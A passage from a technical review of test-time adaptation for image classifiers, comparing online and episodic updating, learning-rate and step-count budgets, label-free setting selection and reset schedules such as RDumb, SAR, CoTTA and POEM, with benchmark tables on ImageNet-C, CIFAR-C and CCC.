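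Online updating regains its advantage when a method accounts for the class mix. NOTE, which learns from a memory balanced across predicted classes, had 25.7% error online and 39.2% episodic on the correlated CIFAR-10-C stream. On ImageNet-C, its error was 72.2% online and 81.8% episodic. The conditions in this stream also change, so a changing stream doesn't by itself rule out carrying parameters over.

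### The Waterbirds exception

Some shifts change how an object relates to its surroundings. The Waterbirds dataset consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. In training, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a classifier can learn to classify birds by the background. The test set contains many waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. The usual metric is the error on the combination of bird and background where the classifier does worst.

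Zhao and colleagues report a worst-group error of 29.1% for the unadapted model, 38.1% with new statistics, 37.7% for episodic Tent and 24.2% for online Tent. New statistics thus raised the error by 9 points. The episodic step lowered it by only 0.4 points, while accumulated steps brought it 4.9 points below the unadapted model's. This fits the pattern for a stationary shift, because the relation between birds and backgrounds differs from training in the same way throughout the test.

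Tent's gain on Waterbirds relies on oracle model selection, which uses labels, and Zhao and colleagues warn that Tent may not improve without it. On ColoredMNIST, where a digit's colour misleads the classifier, even selecting with labels helped little. Tent's error was 83.9% in episodic mode and 84.3% online, compared with 85.6% without adaptation and 50% for random guessing.

### Hostile inputs

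Batch dependency also matters for security. Research on attacks against test-time adaptation has found that people who can submit inputs to an adapting model can choose ones that make its updates lower its accuracy for later users, without altering the weights directly. With online updating, the harm can last until something restores the parameters. Episodic updating limits the harm to the batch that contains the hostile inputs, but the other images in that batch share its normalization statistics and its update, so users whose inputs are batched together can still affect one another's predictions.

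## Learning rate and number of steps

The effect of earlier batches on later predictions depends on how far each update moves the parameters. The learning rate r, which scales each gradient step, and the number of steps K on each batch control this distance. The same values of r and K move the parameters by very different amounts in online and episodic modes.

### How far the parameters can move

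Suppose the entropy gradient over all the scales γ and shifts β has a roughly constant norm G. With learning rate r, K steps on one batch can then move the parameters by at most about rKG. Episodic updating restores the trained values before the next batch, so the parameters never move further than this from those values. Online updating keeps the changes from each batch, so the parameters can move by up to about rKNG after N batches.

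Wang and colleagues run Tent on ImageNet with a learning rate of 0.00025, batches of 64 and one step per batch. Each ImageNet-C condition has 50,000 images, which make 782 batches, so the limit on parameter movement is 0.00025 gradient lengths for episodic updating and 782 × 0.00025 = 0.196 for online updating.

Momentum widens the gap between online and episodic updating. *Adapt in the Wild* gives Tent's momentum as 0.9. If every gradient is the same, the running sum in online updating approaches 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times a single gradient. A one-step episodic update doesn't get this increase, because its sum starts from zero each time.

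Disagreement between batches shortens the distance. If their gradients pointed in unrelated directions, the distance would grow with √N instead of N. The table gives the distance in gradient lengths for each case.

| Mode | No momentum | Momentum 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic, 1 step | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| Episodic, 10 steps | 0.0025 | 0.010 |
| Online, 782 batches, gradients unrelated | 0.007 | 0.07 |
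| Online, 782 batches, gradients agree | 0.196 | 1.93 |

A real stream falls between the last two rows, because its gradients share a direction but also contain batch noise. Even with unrelated gradients and no momentum, online updating moves the parameters 28 times as far as a single episodic step.

### Trading rate against steps

The budget implies that ten steps at one rate should have about the same effect as one step at ten times that rate, as long as the gradient changes little along the way. *VITA* (2025) tests this clearly, although it does not minimize entropy. It adapts a small module attached to a vision-language model to estimate progress through a task. The table pairs settings with the same product rK, and higher scores are better.

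| rK | Fewer, larger steps | Score | More, smaller steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 step at 0.01 | 0.454 | 10 steps at 0.001 | 0.453 |
| 0.05 | 1 step at 0.05 | 0.746 | 5 steps at 0.01 | 0.744 |
| 0.1 | 1 step at 0.1 | 0.783 | 10 steps at 0.01 | 0.781 |
| 0.5 | 5 steps at 0.1 | 0.512 | 10 steps at 0.05 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 1 step at 1 | 0.299 | 10 steps at 0.1 | 0.369 |

The paired scores differ by no more than 0.003 when the product of the learning rate and the number of steps is at most 0.5. The difference is larger at a product of 1, probably because a single step is then too large for the gradient at its starting point to remain accurate. The best product is 0.1, and a product ten times larger or smaller does much worse.

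### Why a shared learning rate biases the comparison

If accuracy depends on how far the parameters move in total, online and episodic updating need different settings. With the same learning rate, one step per batch and no momentum, an online prediction reflects about 390 updates on average over 782 batches, while an episodic prediction reflects at most one. Episodic updating therefore needs a higher learning rate or more steps, though not 390 times as many, because all its steps fit the noise of a single batch.

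Comparing online and episodic updating at a single learning rate favours whichever mode the rate suits. Niu and colleagues ran both modes of Tent at 0.00025, the rate Wang and colleagues had used for online updating on ImageNet, and online updating led by 12.0 points on ImageNet-C. The choice of rate probably explains only part of that lead, because online updating still led by 8.4 points in TTAB, where Zhao and colleagues used the labels to choose the number of episodic steps.

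A learning rate chosen for episodic updating would reverse the bias, putting online updating at a disadvantage. A step large enough to help when starting from the source model's parameters would, after several hundred online updates, move the parameters far past the region where they help.

### TTAB's grid of rates and steps

Zhao and colleagues measured this sensitivity in TTAB by running Tent and SHOT online on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, over a grid of learning rates and step counts. A poor combination lowered accuracy by up to 59.2% for Tent and 64.4% for SHOT. They do not specify whether these are percentage points, but losses that large in points would leave a ten-class model near the 10% it would get by guessing. The common practice of fixing one step per batch and varying the learning rate slightly did not reliably improve accuracy on Gaussian noise or any other corruption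 type.

The useful range of learning rates and step counts can be narrow. With SHOT at a relatively small learning rate, taking more steps per batch raised accuracy from 69.2% to 70.9%, but adding still more lowered it to 68.4%. With one step per batch and a large learning rate, SHOT's accuracy declined as the stream went on. Zhao and colleagues attribute both declines to over-adaptation to previous batches.

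### Choosing the best step for each batch

Zhao and colleagues used test labels to choose the number of steps for each batch, keeping the parameters from whichever of up to 50 steps classified it best. Even so, with online updating, accuracy improved over the first several batches and then dropped quickly. This happened with SHOT at every learning rate they tried, and they saw the same problem with Tent and NOTE.

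The procedure uses the labels to choose the best parameters for the current batch, but the next batch has to start from those parameters. Suppose the starting parameters classify 45 of 64 images correctly, and the parameters after 30 steps classify 46. The procedure keeps the later parameters because of one image, even if those 30 steps lower accuracy on the rest of the stream. On the next batch it can take more steps or none, but it cannot return to the trained parameters. After 20 such batches, the model would be 600 steps from its trained parameters, compared with 20 steps for ordinary online updating.

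Batch dependency is most damaging here because each choice is optimal by its own measure but harms later batches. TTAB's grid search avoids this problem by scoring each fixed pair of learning rate and step count on accuracy over the whole stream, so a setting that helps early but hurts later scores badly. Penalties on drift only partly reduced the dependency, and they added settings that need tuning.

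Episodic updating removes batch dependency completely, but users must still choose the learning rate r and the number of steps K, and they have no labels to guide the choice at deployment. In Wu and colleagues' episodic speech experiments, three unfiltered steps gave better transcripts than one, but five gave worse transcripts than three.

### Scaling the rate with batch size

Wang and colleagues chose smaller batches than in training to save memory, and they lowered the learning rate by the same factor. Applied to their ImageNet setting, the rule is

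r(B) = 0.00025 × B / 64

for batches of B images. For online updating, the budget explains why this is sensible. A stream of M images gives M/B updates, so the total distance is at most r(B) × M/B = 0.00025 × M/64, which does not depend on the batch size. For a one-step episodic update, the distance is r(B) itself, which shrinks with the batch. The table assumes 50,000 images and no momentum.

| Batch size | Rate under the rule | Updates | Online limit | Episodic limit |
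|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.001 | 196 | 0.195 | 0.001 |
| 64 | 0.00025 | 782 | 0.195 | 0.00025 |
| 8 | 0.000031 | 6,250 | 0.195 | 0.000031 |
| 1 | 0.0000039 | 50,000 | 0.195 | 0.0000039 |

Lowering the learning rate for small batches makes sense in online updating because the updates accumulate from batch to batch. Episodic updating resets the model each time, so applying the same rule to single images would leave the model almost unchanged.

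The budget may also explain why Tent did best at a middle batch size in the tests by Guha Majumdar and Saha. They describe a single learning rate of 0.001, so increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 would have cut the online budget about sixteenfold.

The rule cannot correct normalization statistics estimated from too few images, and it does not guarantee stability. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) runs EATA with batches of 8 on a stream whose mix of classes changes. It uses a learning rate of 0.00001 as the setting that is stable across runs and 0.0006 as an "aggressive" setting. For a ResNet-50, the rule would give 0.000031, about three times the stable rate.

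### Choosing settings without labels

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, asked how well an experimenter could choose these settings without the test labels. They ran each method with four learning rates from 0.0000156 to 0.001, with and without momentum of 0.9, using batches of ten. Under the budget above, the most aggressive combination can move an online model about 640 times as far as the mildest. They then applied several rules for picking a winner:

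- **Source accuracy:** the adapted model's accuracy on labelled data from the training distribution.
- **Another benchmark:** the setting that works best on a different labelled dataset.
- **Entropy:** the setting with the lowest entropy over the stream.
- **Consistency:** the setting whose predictions change least when the images are slightly altered.
- **Neighbourhood density:** the setting that gathers test images into the densest groups.
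- **100 labels:** accuracy on 100 randomly chosen, labelled test images.

The table compares Tent, which updates online through the whole sequence of corruptions, with MEMO, which resets after each image. It gives accuracy in per cent, and the last row uses all the test labels.

| Selection rule | Tent, CIFAR-100-C | MEMO, CIFAR-100-C | Tent, ImageNet-C | MEMO, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.55 | 53.55 | 17.97 | 17.97 |
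| Source accuracy | 59.93 | 60.66 | 27.98 | 24.17 |
| Another benchmark | 59.56 | 61.08 | 31.08 | 23.93 |
| Entropy | 5.32 | 61.03 | 1.52 | 22.55 |
| Consistency | 59.56 | 59.32 | 29.79 | 24.37 |
| Neighbourhood density | 40.78 | 60.66 | 27.97 | 23.37 |
| 100 labels | 59.17 | 60.87 | 30.29 | 23.59 |
| All labels (oracle) | 60.16 | 61.28 | 31.37 | 25.01 |

Choosing settings by lowest entropy fails badly for Tent because a collapsed model has very low entropy, so the rule selects the setting that collapsed most. Choosing by consistency worked well for Tent on both benchmarks, and Cygert and colleagues recommend it for entropy-minimizing methods when no labels exist. They also warn that good and bad settings can have nearly the same consistency score. With a hundred labels, Tent came within about one point of the oracle, so labelling a small set looks worthwhile wherever it is possible.

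MEMO's results hardly depend on the rule. Because the model is reset for each image, a bad setting slightly lowers accuracy on each one but cannot start a collapse. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this robustness, because momentum does not affect a single step from an empty optimizer state. If MEMO took one step per image, only four of its eight settings were effectively distinct. MEMO's stability also came with lower accuracy on ImageNet-C, where its best result was 6.4 points below Tent's.

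On DomainNet-126, a set of images in four visual styles, Tent was less accurate than the unadapted model at every setting in the grid. Even with the oracle, its accuracy was 52.2%, compared with 54.7% for the unadapted model. Lowering the learning rate to zero would not have recovered the unadapted model's accuracy, because Tent would then become the statistics-only baseline.

The choice of rule also changed how the methods ranked. With the oracle, EATA ranked second and Tent sixth. Under four of the five rules that use no test labels, Tent did better than EATA. EATA has more settings to tune, so access to labels helps it more.

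All these rules except the one that uses another benchmark require running every setting over the stream before choosing one. For Tent, an operator would need eight copies of the model, or a recorded sample of the stream to test the settings on.

### Longer streams need smaller steps

A setting that works on one stream can fail on a longer one, even if the images are the same. Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C stream ten times and still chose settings on another benchmark. Tent's accuracy was 28.7%, compared with 60.4% for the setting chosen using the test labels. On the original stream, the same selection method had come within 0.6 points of the setting chosen using the test labels.

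This follows from the budget, since ten times as many batches mean an online model can move ten times as far, while an episodic model's limit stays the same. The oracle still found a setting that worked on the longer stream, so the grid contained a safer choice, but the short benchmark gave no reason to prefer it. Tuning an online method therefore requires knowing roughly how many updates it will make between resets.

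A very small learning rate can keep a model from following changes in the stream. *Remembering by Reconstructing* (2026) adapts a model to video by a different kind of test-time training. Performance was stable for rates between 0.02 and 0.2. At lower rates the model adapted too slowly to new conditions, and at higher rates it was unstable. This tenfold range is encouraging, but it was found by measuring performance on a test stream, which an operator could not do.

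### Do good rates carry over to other models and data?

The best learning rate can depend heavily on how the network was trained, so a published rate may not suit a different network. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) tested networks trained on unlabelled images with two methods, DINO and MoCo. It tried rates of 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001, scaled by batch size, and kept the one with the lowest test error. Tent's best rate on ImageNet-C was 0.001 for DINO and 0.000001 for MoCo. These are the highest and lowest rates tried, so the true gap could be wider than a thousandfold, and the MoCo network may have done best with almost no entropy step.

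The gap is smaller among ordinary vision transformers, but it still matters. *Adapt in the Wild* uses a learning rate of 0.001 for Tent. *Later Is Better* (2026), which studies how to speed up vision transformers on shifted images, used a stability test to choose 0.0001 for the base-sized network and 0.0005 for the small one, then kept those rates fixed.

The best learning rate varies less in some recent work. *Ramen* (2026), which adapts vision-language models on selected examples from a memory, reports that the best rate was highly consistent across datasets and sizes of vision transformer. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) chose the rate for each benchmark using only the other benchmarks, and got 0.00003 for every residual network and 0.00001 for every vision transformer. Those rates are for the continual-learning half of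 the system, which trains on images from each new domain, so they are weak evidence about entropy minimization.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tuned the learning rates of several methods with labels on a long version of ImageNet-C, then used those rates on its other datasets. AdaContrast and RoTTA improved, but CoTTA did better at its default rate. When the study instead tuned the rate with labels on each dataset separately, CoTTA beat the study's own method in some cases. The ranking of methods on long streams can therefore depend on how their learning rates were set.

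### Setting the rate during the stream

A system could also adjust its learning rate as it runs. *Fed-ADE* (2026) does this in federated learning, where many devices each adapt a local model and share what they learn. Each device estimates the size of its own shift from unlabelled data and sets its learning rate accordingly. This is riskier with entropy minimization, because a large shift often makes more predictions wrong. Larger steps would probably not have helped on the shift from handwritten digits to house numbers, where Tent did worse than no adaptation.

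*Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* mentions another option but does not use it, which is to tune the learning rate with hypergradients (gradients of the loss with respect to the learning rate). Without labels, the loss would have to be entropy or something like it, so tuning would tend towards the rate that lowers entropy fastest. That risks the same failure as selecting settings by entropy.

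*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) found a similar weakness in medical image segmentation, where performance was highly sensitive to the learning rate, the number of steps and the number of layers adapted. Methods that adjust these settings using entropy or consistency gave unstable results across hospitals, because both signals fluctuate under shift and noise. The paper recommends deciding for each case whether to update and by how much.

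A trial run can also miss collapse, because collapse is partly random. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, repeated adaptation to ImageNet-C fog one hundred times, and recent methods collapsed in up to two-thirds of the runs. If a setting collapses in a third of runs, a single trial will miss it two-thirds of the time, and three trials will all miss it about 30% of the time.

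## Schedules between the two: resetting at intervals, on detection or in part

Because a trial run can miss a collapse, several methods let updates accumulate for a while and then undo some or all of them. They differ in what triggers the reset and how much it undoes.

### RDumb's fixed interval

Press and colleagues designed RDumb as a deliberately simple baseline. It runs ETA, the filtered form of entropy minimization, and restores the trained parameters every 1,000 steps. For each batch of 64 images, it does the following:

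1. It predicts, using the batch's own normalization statistics.
2. It gives each image a weight. The weight is zero if the prediction's entropy H is above H₀ = 0.4 ln 1000 = 2.76, or if the prediction is too similar to the running average of past predictions. Otherwise the weight is exp(H₀ − H).
3. It takes one gradient step on the weighted entropy.
4. After every 1,000th step, it restores γ and β.

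An image with entropy 1.0 gets a weight of 5.8, one with entropy 2.5 gets 1.3, and one with entropy 3.0 gets none.

Press and colleagues chose the reset interval using the four corruption types that the benchmark sets aside for tuning. They placed these one after another at severity 5, repeated the sequence until it reached 750,000 images, and tested every order of the four.

| Reset interval (steps) | Images between resets | Accuracy (%) | Implied accuracy over the added steps (%) |
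|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 8,000 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| 250 | 16,000 | 44.4 | 46.7 |
| 500 | 32,000 | 46.0 | 47.6 |
| 1,000 | 64,000 | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| 1,500 | 96,000 | 46.5 | 46.1 |
| 2,000 | 128,000 | 46.4 | 46.1 |

The last column follows from the others if accuracy depends only on the number of steps since the last reset. The average over 250 steps is then the mean of the accuracies over the first 125 and the next 125, so accuracy over the next 125 must be 2 × 44.4 − 42.1 = 46.7%. The assumption is rough because the corruption also changes along the stream.

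The curve has this shape because ETA's accuracy peaks about 200 steps after a fresh start and then declines slowly. An interval of 125 steps ends before the peak, but the best interval is five times longer than the time to the peak. If a(T) is the accuracy T steps after a reset and A(T) is the average accuracy since the reset, then

dA/dT = (a(T) − A(T)) / T

A longer interval T raises the average A(T) as long as a(T) is above it, even if a(T) is already falling. Because the slow start lowers the average, a(T) has to fall for some time before a reset helps.

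Waiting too long to reset worsens the result by only 0.3 points at 2,000 steps in this test. On a longer stream, it can eliminate nearly all accuracy. On CCC-Medium, ETA scored 1.1% with no resets and 38.9% with a reset every 1,000 steps. Both runs use the same loss, so the resets account for the whole difference.

### Resets compared with a weight penalty

EATA, the strongest earlier method in Press and colleagues' tests, never resets. It adds a penalty to the loss for moving away from the trained parameters:

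λ Σᵢ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ is an adapted parameter, θᵢ⁰ is its trained value, ωᵢ is an estimate of how much the model's predictions depend on θᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the entropy gradient on a parameter stays at g, the parameter stops moving once it is g/(2λωᵢ) away from its trained value, whereas without the penalty it would keep moving. The penalty therefore limits the distance at every step but also slows useful adaptation.

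The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in per cent. Concatenated 3D corruptions is a similar stream whose corruptions depend on the geometry of the scene.

| Method | Concatenated ImageNet-C | Concatenated 3D corruptions | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA, λ = 2,000 | 41.8 | 43.6 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| EATA, λ = 100 | 46.7 | not reported | 47.7 | 36.5 | 3.8 |
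| RDumb | 46.5 | 45.2 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

RDumb beat standard EATA on all five streams, although its leads on CCC-Easy and CCC-Hard were about the size of the spread between runs. The weaker penalty had the best accuracy on the held-out corruptions, 47.1%, and let EATA match RDumb on concatenated ImageNet-C, but it more than halved EATA's accuracy on CCC-Hard. Press and colleagues chose RDumb's interval on the same held-out corruptions, and it carried over to CCC without a similar drop in accuracy.

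Resets also make other settings less risky. When Press and colleagues raised the entropy threshold H₀ to 0.7 ln 1000, which lets in many more uncertain images, EATA's accuracy fell almost to chance on every level of CCC, while RDumb's did not. With a vision transformer on CCC-Medium, RDumb scored 50.2%, the unadapted model 42.0%, and EATA less than the unadapted model.

Resetting at a fixed interval doesn't always improve accuracy. Press and colleagues tested nine networks on CCC-Hard, and on one of them, a Swin transformer, RDumb was less accurate than no adaptation (8.0% against 9.3%). Resetting limits how long bad updates can build up, but the updates within each interval can still reduce accuracy.

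### Resetting when the predictions drift

A fixed interval ignores what is happening in the stream. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, keeps RDumb's adaptation but replaces the counter with a drift detector. One version tracks the entropy of the predictions with a running mean μ and standard deviation σ, and triggers a reset when

|H − μ| / σ > k

The best value of k in Mishra's experiments was 2.5. If recent entropy has averaged 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a value of 3.6 scores 3 and triggers a reset, while 3.4 scores 2 and does not. Because the score is an absolute value, a sudden fall in entropy also counts as drift. A second version applies the same test to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current prediction and a reference representing the model's past predictions. This can detect a change in which classes the model predicts even when its confidence stays the same.

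Each detector comes with two kinds of reset. A full reset restores the trained parameters and the optimizer's state. A soft reset moves the parameters part of the way back:

θ ← λθ₀ + (1 − λ)θ

λ is the share of the distance to undo, and the preferred value was 0.5. Mishra ran all four combinations on a ResNet-50 over nine CCC-Medium streams of one million images each, with three random seeds at each of three speeds. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Speed is the number of images between small steps in the corruption, so 1,000 is the fastest.

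| Speed | Unadapted | RDumb | Entropy detector, full reset | KL detector, full reset | Entropy detector, soft reset | KL detector, soft reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.84 | 37.41 | 43.13 | 42.68 | 40.16 | 43.35 |
| 2,000 | 17.22 | 42.71 | 44.25 | 43.53 | 40.59 | 37.77 |
| 5,000 | 17.47 | 44.71 | 45.22 | 45.03 | 44.28 | 43.82 |
| Average | 16.84 | 41.61 | 44.20 | 43.75 | 41.67 | 41.65 |

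The abstract claims a gain of 2 to 3 points, which matches the averages for full resets, 2.6 and 2.1 points. The introduction and conclusion claim 3 to 5 points, which the averages don't support. Most of the gain comes from the fastest streams, where the entropy detector led RDumb by 5.7 points, compared with 0.5 points on the slowest.

This pattern makes sense given how long the transitions last. At the fastest speed, an average CCC-Medium transition takes about 34,000 images. With batches of 64, RDumb resets once every 64,000 images and spends much of that time with parameters adapted to an earlier corruption. At the slowest speed, a transition takes about 170,000 images, and RDumb resets two or three times per transition.

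Soft resets gained nothing on average. Mishra's separate test of reset strength gives 44.3% for λ = 0.5, well above either soft-reset average in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Mishra also picked the thresholds on CCC-Medium itself, whereas RDumb's interval came from other data, so part of the lead over RDumb may come from tuning. The detector may also miss a gradual collapse, because the running mean follows a slow decline and the model might never produce a value far enough from its recent average to trigger a reset. These streams may not expose that weakness.

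### Watching for collapse instead of change

Other methods look for signs of collapse instead, because a change in the stream doesn't always harm the model and a model can collapse while the stream stays the same. SAR keeps a moving average of the entropy and restores the trained parameters when that average falls below 0.2, about the entropy of a prediction that gives one class 95% and another 5%. Entropy may be this low because the images are easy and the confident predictions are right, so the rule can reset a model that hasn't collapsed. It can also reset too late or not at all if accuracy falls while entropy stays above the threshold.

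Hoang and colleagues define collapse by its effect on the classes: a model has collapsed when it stops predicting some classes that still occur in the stream. This suggests monitoring the mix of predicted classes. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, average the raw class scores over a batch, convert the result to probabilities p̂, and compute the concentration

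C = Σ_c p̂_c log p̂_c

This is the entropy with its sign reversed, so it rises as the batch's predictions concentrate on fewer classes. With three classes, an average prediction of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives −1.03 and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) gives −0.39. The method resets when C exceeds its running average. Lim and colleagues start the running average at a high value, which prevents resets during the first batches. They report a correlation of 0.88 between C and accuracy for ETA on CCC-Hard, presumably the magnitude of a negative correlation, since C should rise as accuracy falls.

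Once the running average has come down to the usual level of C, an ordinary fluctuation in C may cross it and trigger a reset. The average's starting value and how quickly it moves would then partly set the interval between resets, much as RDumb's counter does. Concentration also rises when a batch really contains mostly trucks, so a changing mix of classes could trigger resets that the model doesn't need.

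Hwang and colleagues avoid the second problem by testing the model on stored images. Their method, OriTTA, keeps one image for each predicted class and regularly reclassifies them all. It starts with synthetic images made from the trained model and replaces them with stream images that the model classifies confidently. It measures the largest share of stored images that receive the same label. With 1,000 classes, this share is 0.001 if the model still recognizes every stored image and 0.3 if it labels 300 of them "deer". A high share triggers a full reset. A long run of trucks in the stream changes only the image stored for trucks, so it doesn't directly affect the share.

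OriTTA did not collapse in any of a hundred runs on ImageNet-C fog, while recent methods collapsed in up to two-thirds of them. The detector is only one possible reason, because OriTTA also replaces entropy with a loss that pulls features towards fixed target points for each class, and it regularly pulls the stored images towards their target points.

Doloriel and colleagues use a different signal, because they adapt to one image at a time and store none. Their method, SEGA, erases about 10% and then 20% of each image and measures how much the prediction's entropy changes at each stage. They expect an overconfident model's predictions to change more sharply when part of the image is erased. SEGA keeps a running average of this sensitivity and restores the trained parameters when the average exceeds seven times its lowest value so far. It waits at least 50 images before the first reset, so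 a brief early spike has no effect.

With a vision transformer, SEGA had 37.1% error on ImageNet-C, the lowest in Doloriel and colleagues' comparison. They describe the link between sensitivity and collapse as an empirical heuristic and don't claim that one causes the other. They tuned the reset threshold on ImageNet-C and kept the same settings for other datasets, so the results on those datasets are better evidence that the rule generalizes.

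### Restoring part of the network

A full reset discards useful corrections along with harmful ones. CoTTA instead restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their trained values at every step. After n steps, the share of weights never restored is 0.999ⁿ, which is 50% after 693 steps and 37% after 1,000. A weight keeps its changes for about 1,000 steps on average, close to RDumb's reset interval.

RDumb returns the whole network to a state known to work, while CoTTA's network always mixes trained and changed weights. The gradients that update a restored weight also depend on the changed weights around it, which may explain why restoring weights didn't protect CoTTA from collapse on CCC.

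*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* varied the restoring probability on long streams, each made by repeating a benchmark 20 times. The table gives CoTTA's accuracy in per cent.

| Share of weights restored per step | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73.1 | 29.0 | 41.8 | 26.9 |
| 1% | 53.7 | 24.8 | 35.6 | 13.7 |
| 0.1% (default) | 56.0 | 52.8 | 50.5 | 45.6 |
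| 0.01% | 54.7 | 53.7 | 45.0 | 52.9 |
| 0.001% | 54.3 | 53.6 | 49.0 | 55.0 |
| None | 52.7 | 53.5 | 48.9 | 54.5 |

On ImageNet-C and DomainNet-126, CoTTA did better without restoring any weights than with the default restoration rate. On CIFAR-10-C it did best by far when it restored 10% of the weights per step, so that a change lasted only about ten steps. Using the test labels to choose the best rate for each dataset raised the average accuracy from 51.2% to 58.1%, but choosing one rate on ImageNet-C and using it everywhere gave only 51.6%.

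Lim and colleagues choose what to restore by its position in the network. They cite earlier work showing that training on wrong labels damages the layers near the output first, so their method restores those layers and keeps the earlier ones. The share of layers to restore is

r = r₀ + λ_r (C − C̄)

where C̄ is the running average of the concentration, r₀ is a minimum share and λ_r is a scaling factor. The further the concentration rises above its average, the more layers the method restores. With 15 layers and r = 0.5, it restores the last eight.

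Lim and colleagues' method also has a penalty like EATA's, but it pulls important parameters towards a long-run average of their adapted values instead of the trained values. This recovers some of what a reset erased. They report a 44% improvement over the best earlier method on CCC-Hard. That must be a relative gain, since RDumb's accuracy there is below 10%, so it probably amounts to a few percentage points. The method combines selective resets with this penalty and automatic adjustment of its settings, so the overall gain doesn't measure the benefit of restoring only some layers.

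### Keeping several adapted states

If the same conditions keep returning, a system can store what it learned about each one, as Vray and colleagues proposed in 2025 with ReservoirTTA. Doloriel and colleagues describe the method as grouping incoming images by visual style and keeping a separate adapted model for each group. When fog returns, the system can go back to the parameters it adapted in fog, while the parameters for night stay as they were.

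Maharana and colleagues list three difficulties for methods that carry a single set of parameters through frequent changes. Each condition may be too brief to adapt to, new updates overwrite old ones, and a correction for one condition can hurt performance on another. Keeping a separate state for each group of images could help with all three, as long as the system assigns images to the right group.

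However, separate states don't limit the number of updates each one receives. If a condition returns 20 times with 782 batches on each visit, its model accumulates 15,640 updates, far more than RDumb allows between resets. The reservoir therefore still needs either resets or an adaptation method that stays stable on a single condition for a long time. Doloriel and colleagues ran ReservoirTTA on top of SAR, which has a recovery rule. Their strict setting doesn't allow separate models for each condition.

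### Adapting only as far as the evidence supports

A model that barely changes when there is no shift has less adaptation to undo. In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) replace the goal of low entropy with *normal* entropy. Their method, POEM, records the trained model's entropies on unlabelled images from the training distribution. During use, it converts each new entropy to its rank u within that record, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Without a shift, the ranks average 0.5.

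POEM tests for a shift by betting toy money that the ranks will depart from 0.5. Its wealth S starts at 1 and changes with each image:

S_j = S_{j−1} × (1 + ε_j (u_j − 0.5))

POEM sets the stake ε_j, which lies between −2 and 2, using only earlier images. If the ranks tend to be high, a positive stake makes the wealth grow, which counts as evidence of a shift. If there is no shift, the game is fair, so no betting strategy is likely to make the wealth grow much.

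The stake also sets the target for each update. POEM moves the entropy from rank u towards rank

Q(u) = ½εu² + (1 − ε/2)u

With ε = 1, an image at rank 0.80 has a target of 0.72, so the update lowers its entropy. With ε = −1, an image at rank 0.20 has a target of 0.28, so the update raises its entropy. When ε is zero, the target equals the current rank and the parameters don't move. This loss can therefore correct a model that has become overconfident, which entropy minimization can't do because it only pushes towards more confidence.

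On ordinary ImageNet images, POEM, Tent, EATA and SAR all kept roughly the model's original accuracy, but POEM changed its parameters and confidence calibration least. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, with a vision transformer and one image at a time, POEM reached 67.4% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for EATA, 62.2% for Tent and 51.7% without adaptation. On a ResNet-50 with group normalization, it led EATA by only 0.3 points.

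Bar and colleagues found that POEM adapted faster than the other methods on short streams and did about as well as the strongest ones on longer streams. They suggest adding a reset or a penalty for longer streams. The betting test could also trigger resets, but they did not try this. POEM needs unlabelled training-distribution images before deployment, so it is not fully test-time adaptation in the strict sense. A change in the mix of classes can also shift the entropies and trigger unnecessary adaptation.

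### The case against periodic resets

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, from September 2026, objects that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after every reset, while a deployed system should perform steadily, and that a single reset interval is unlikely to suit every stream. Lim and colleagues raise both objections.

The alternative it proposes applies to methods that keep two copies of the network, a *student* and a *teacher*. Gradient descent trains the student to match the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights are usually a slow-moving average of the student's. With a common averaging factor of 0.999, the original trained weights make up 0.999ⁿ of the teacher after n steps, or 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 10,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, and it passes their errors on to the next one. The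 *intransigent teacher* never changes its weights, although it still recomputes its normalization statistics for each batch. The student keeps learning online, but from a teacher whose errors don't build up.

The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of this approach and RDumb. It uses AdaContrast, the method that did best on average with a fixed teacher. CCC is the fastest CCC-Medium stream, and the other four streams each repeat a benchmark 20 times.

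| Method | Batch size | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet-126 | CCC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | any | 56.5 | 18.0 | 36.2 | 54.7 | 16.8 | 36.4 |
| Statistics only | 64 | 79.1 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 54.4 | 27.3 | 46.4 |
| Tent, never reset | 64 | 20.1 | 11.1 | 36.4 | 18.4 | 1.2 | 17.4 |
| RDumb | 64 | 81.1 | 41.7 | 47.5 | 59.0 | 37.0 | 53.3 |
| AdaContrast, fixed teacher | 64 | 85.4 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 23.6 | 50.4 |
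| RDumb | 10 | 76.8 | 34.3 | 40.1 | 51.5 | 28.1 | 46.2 |
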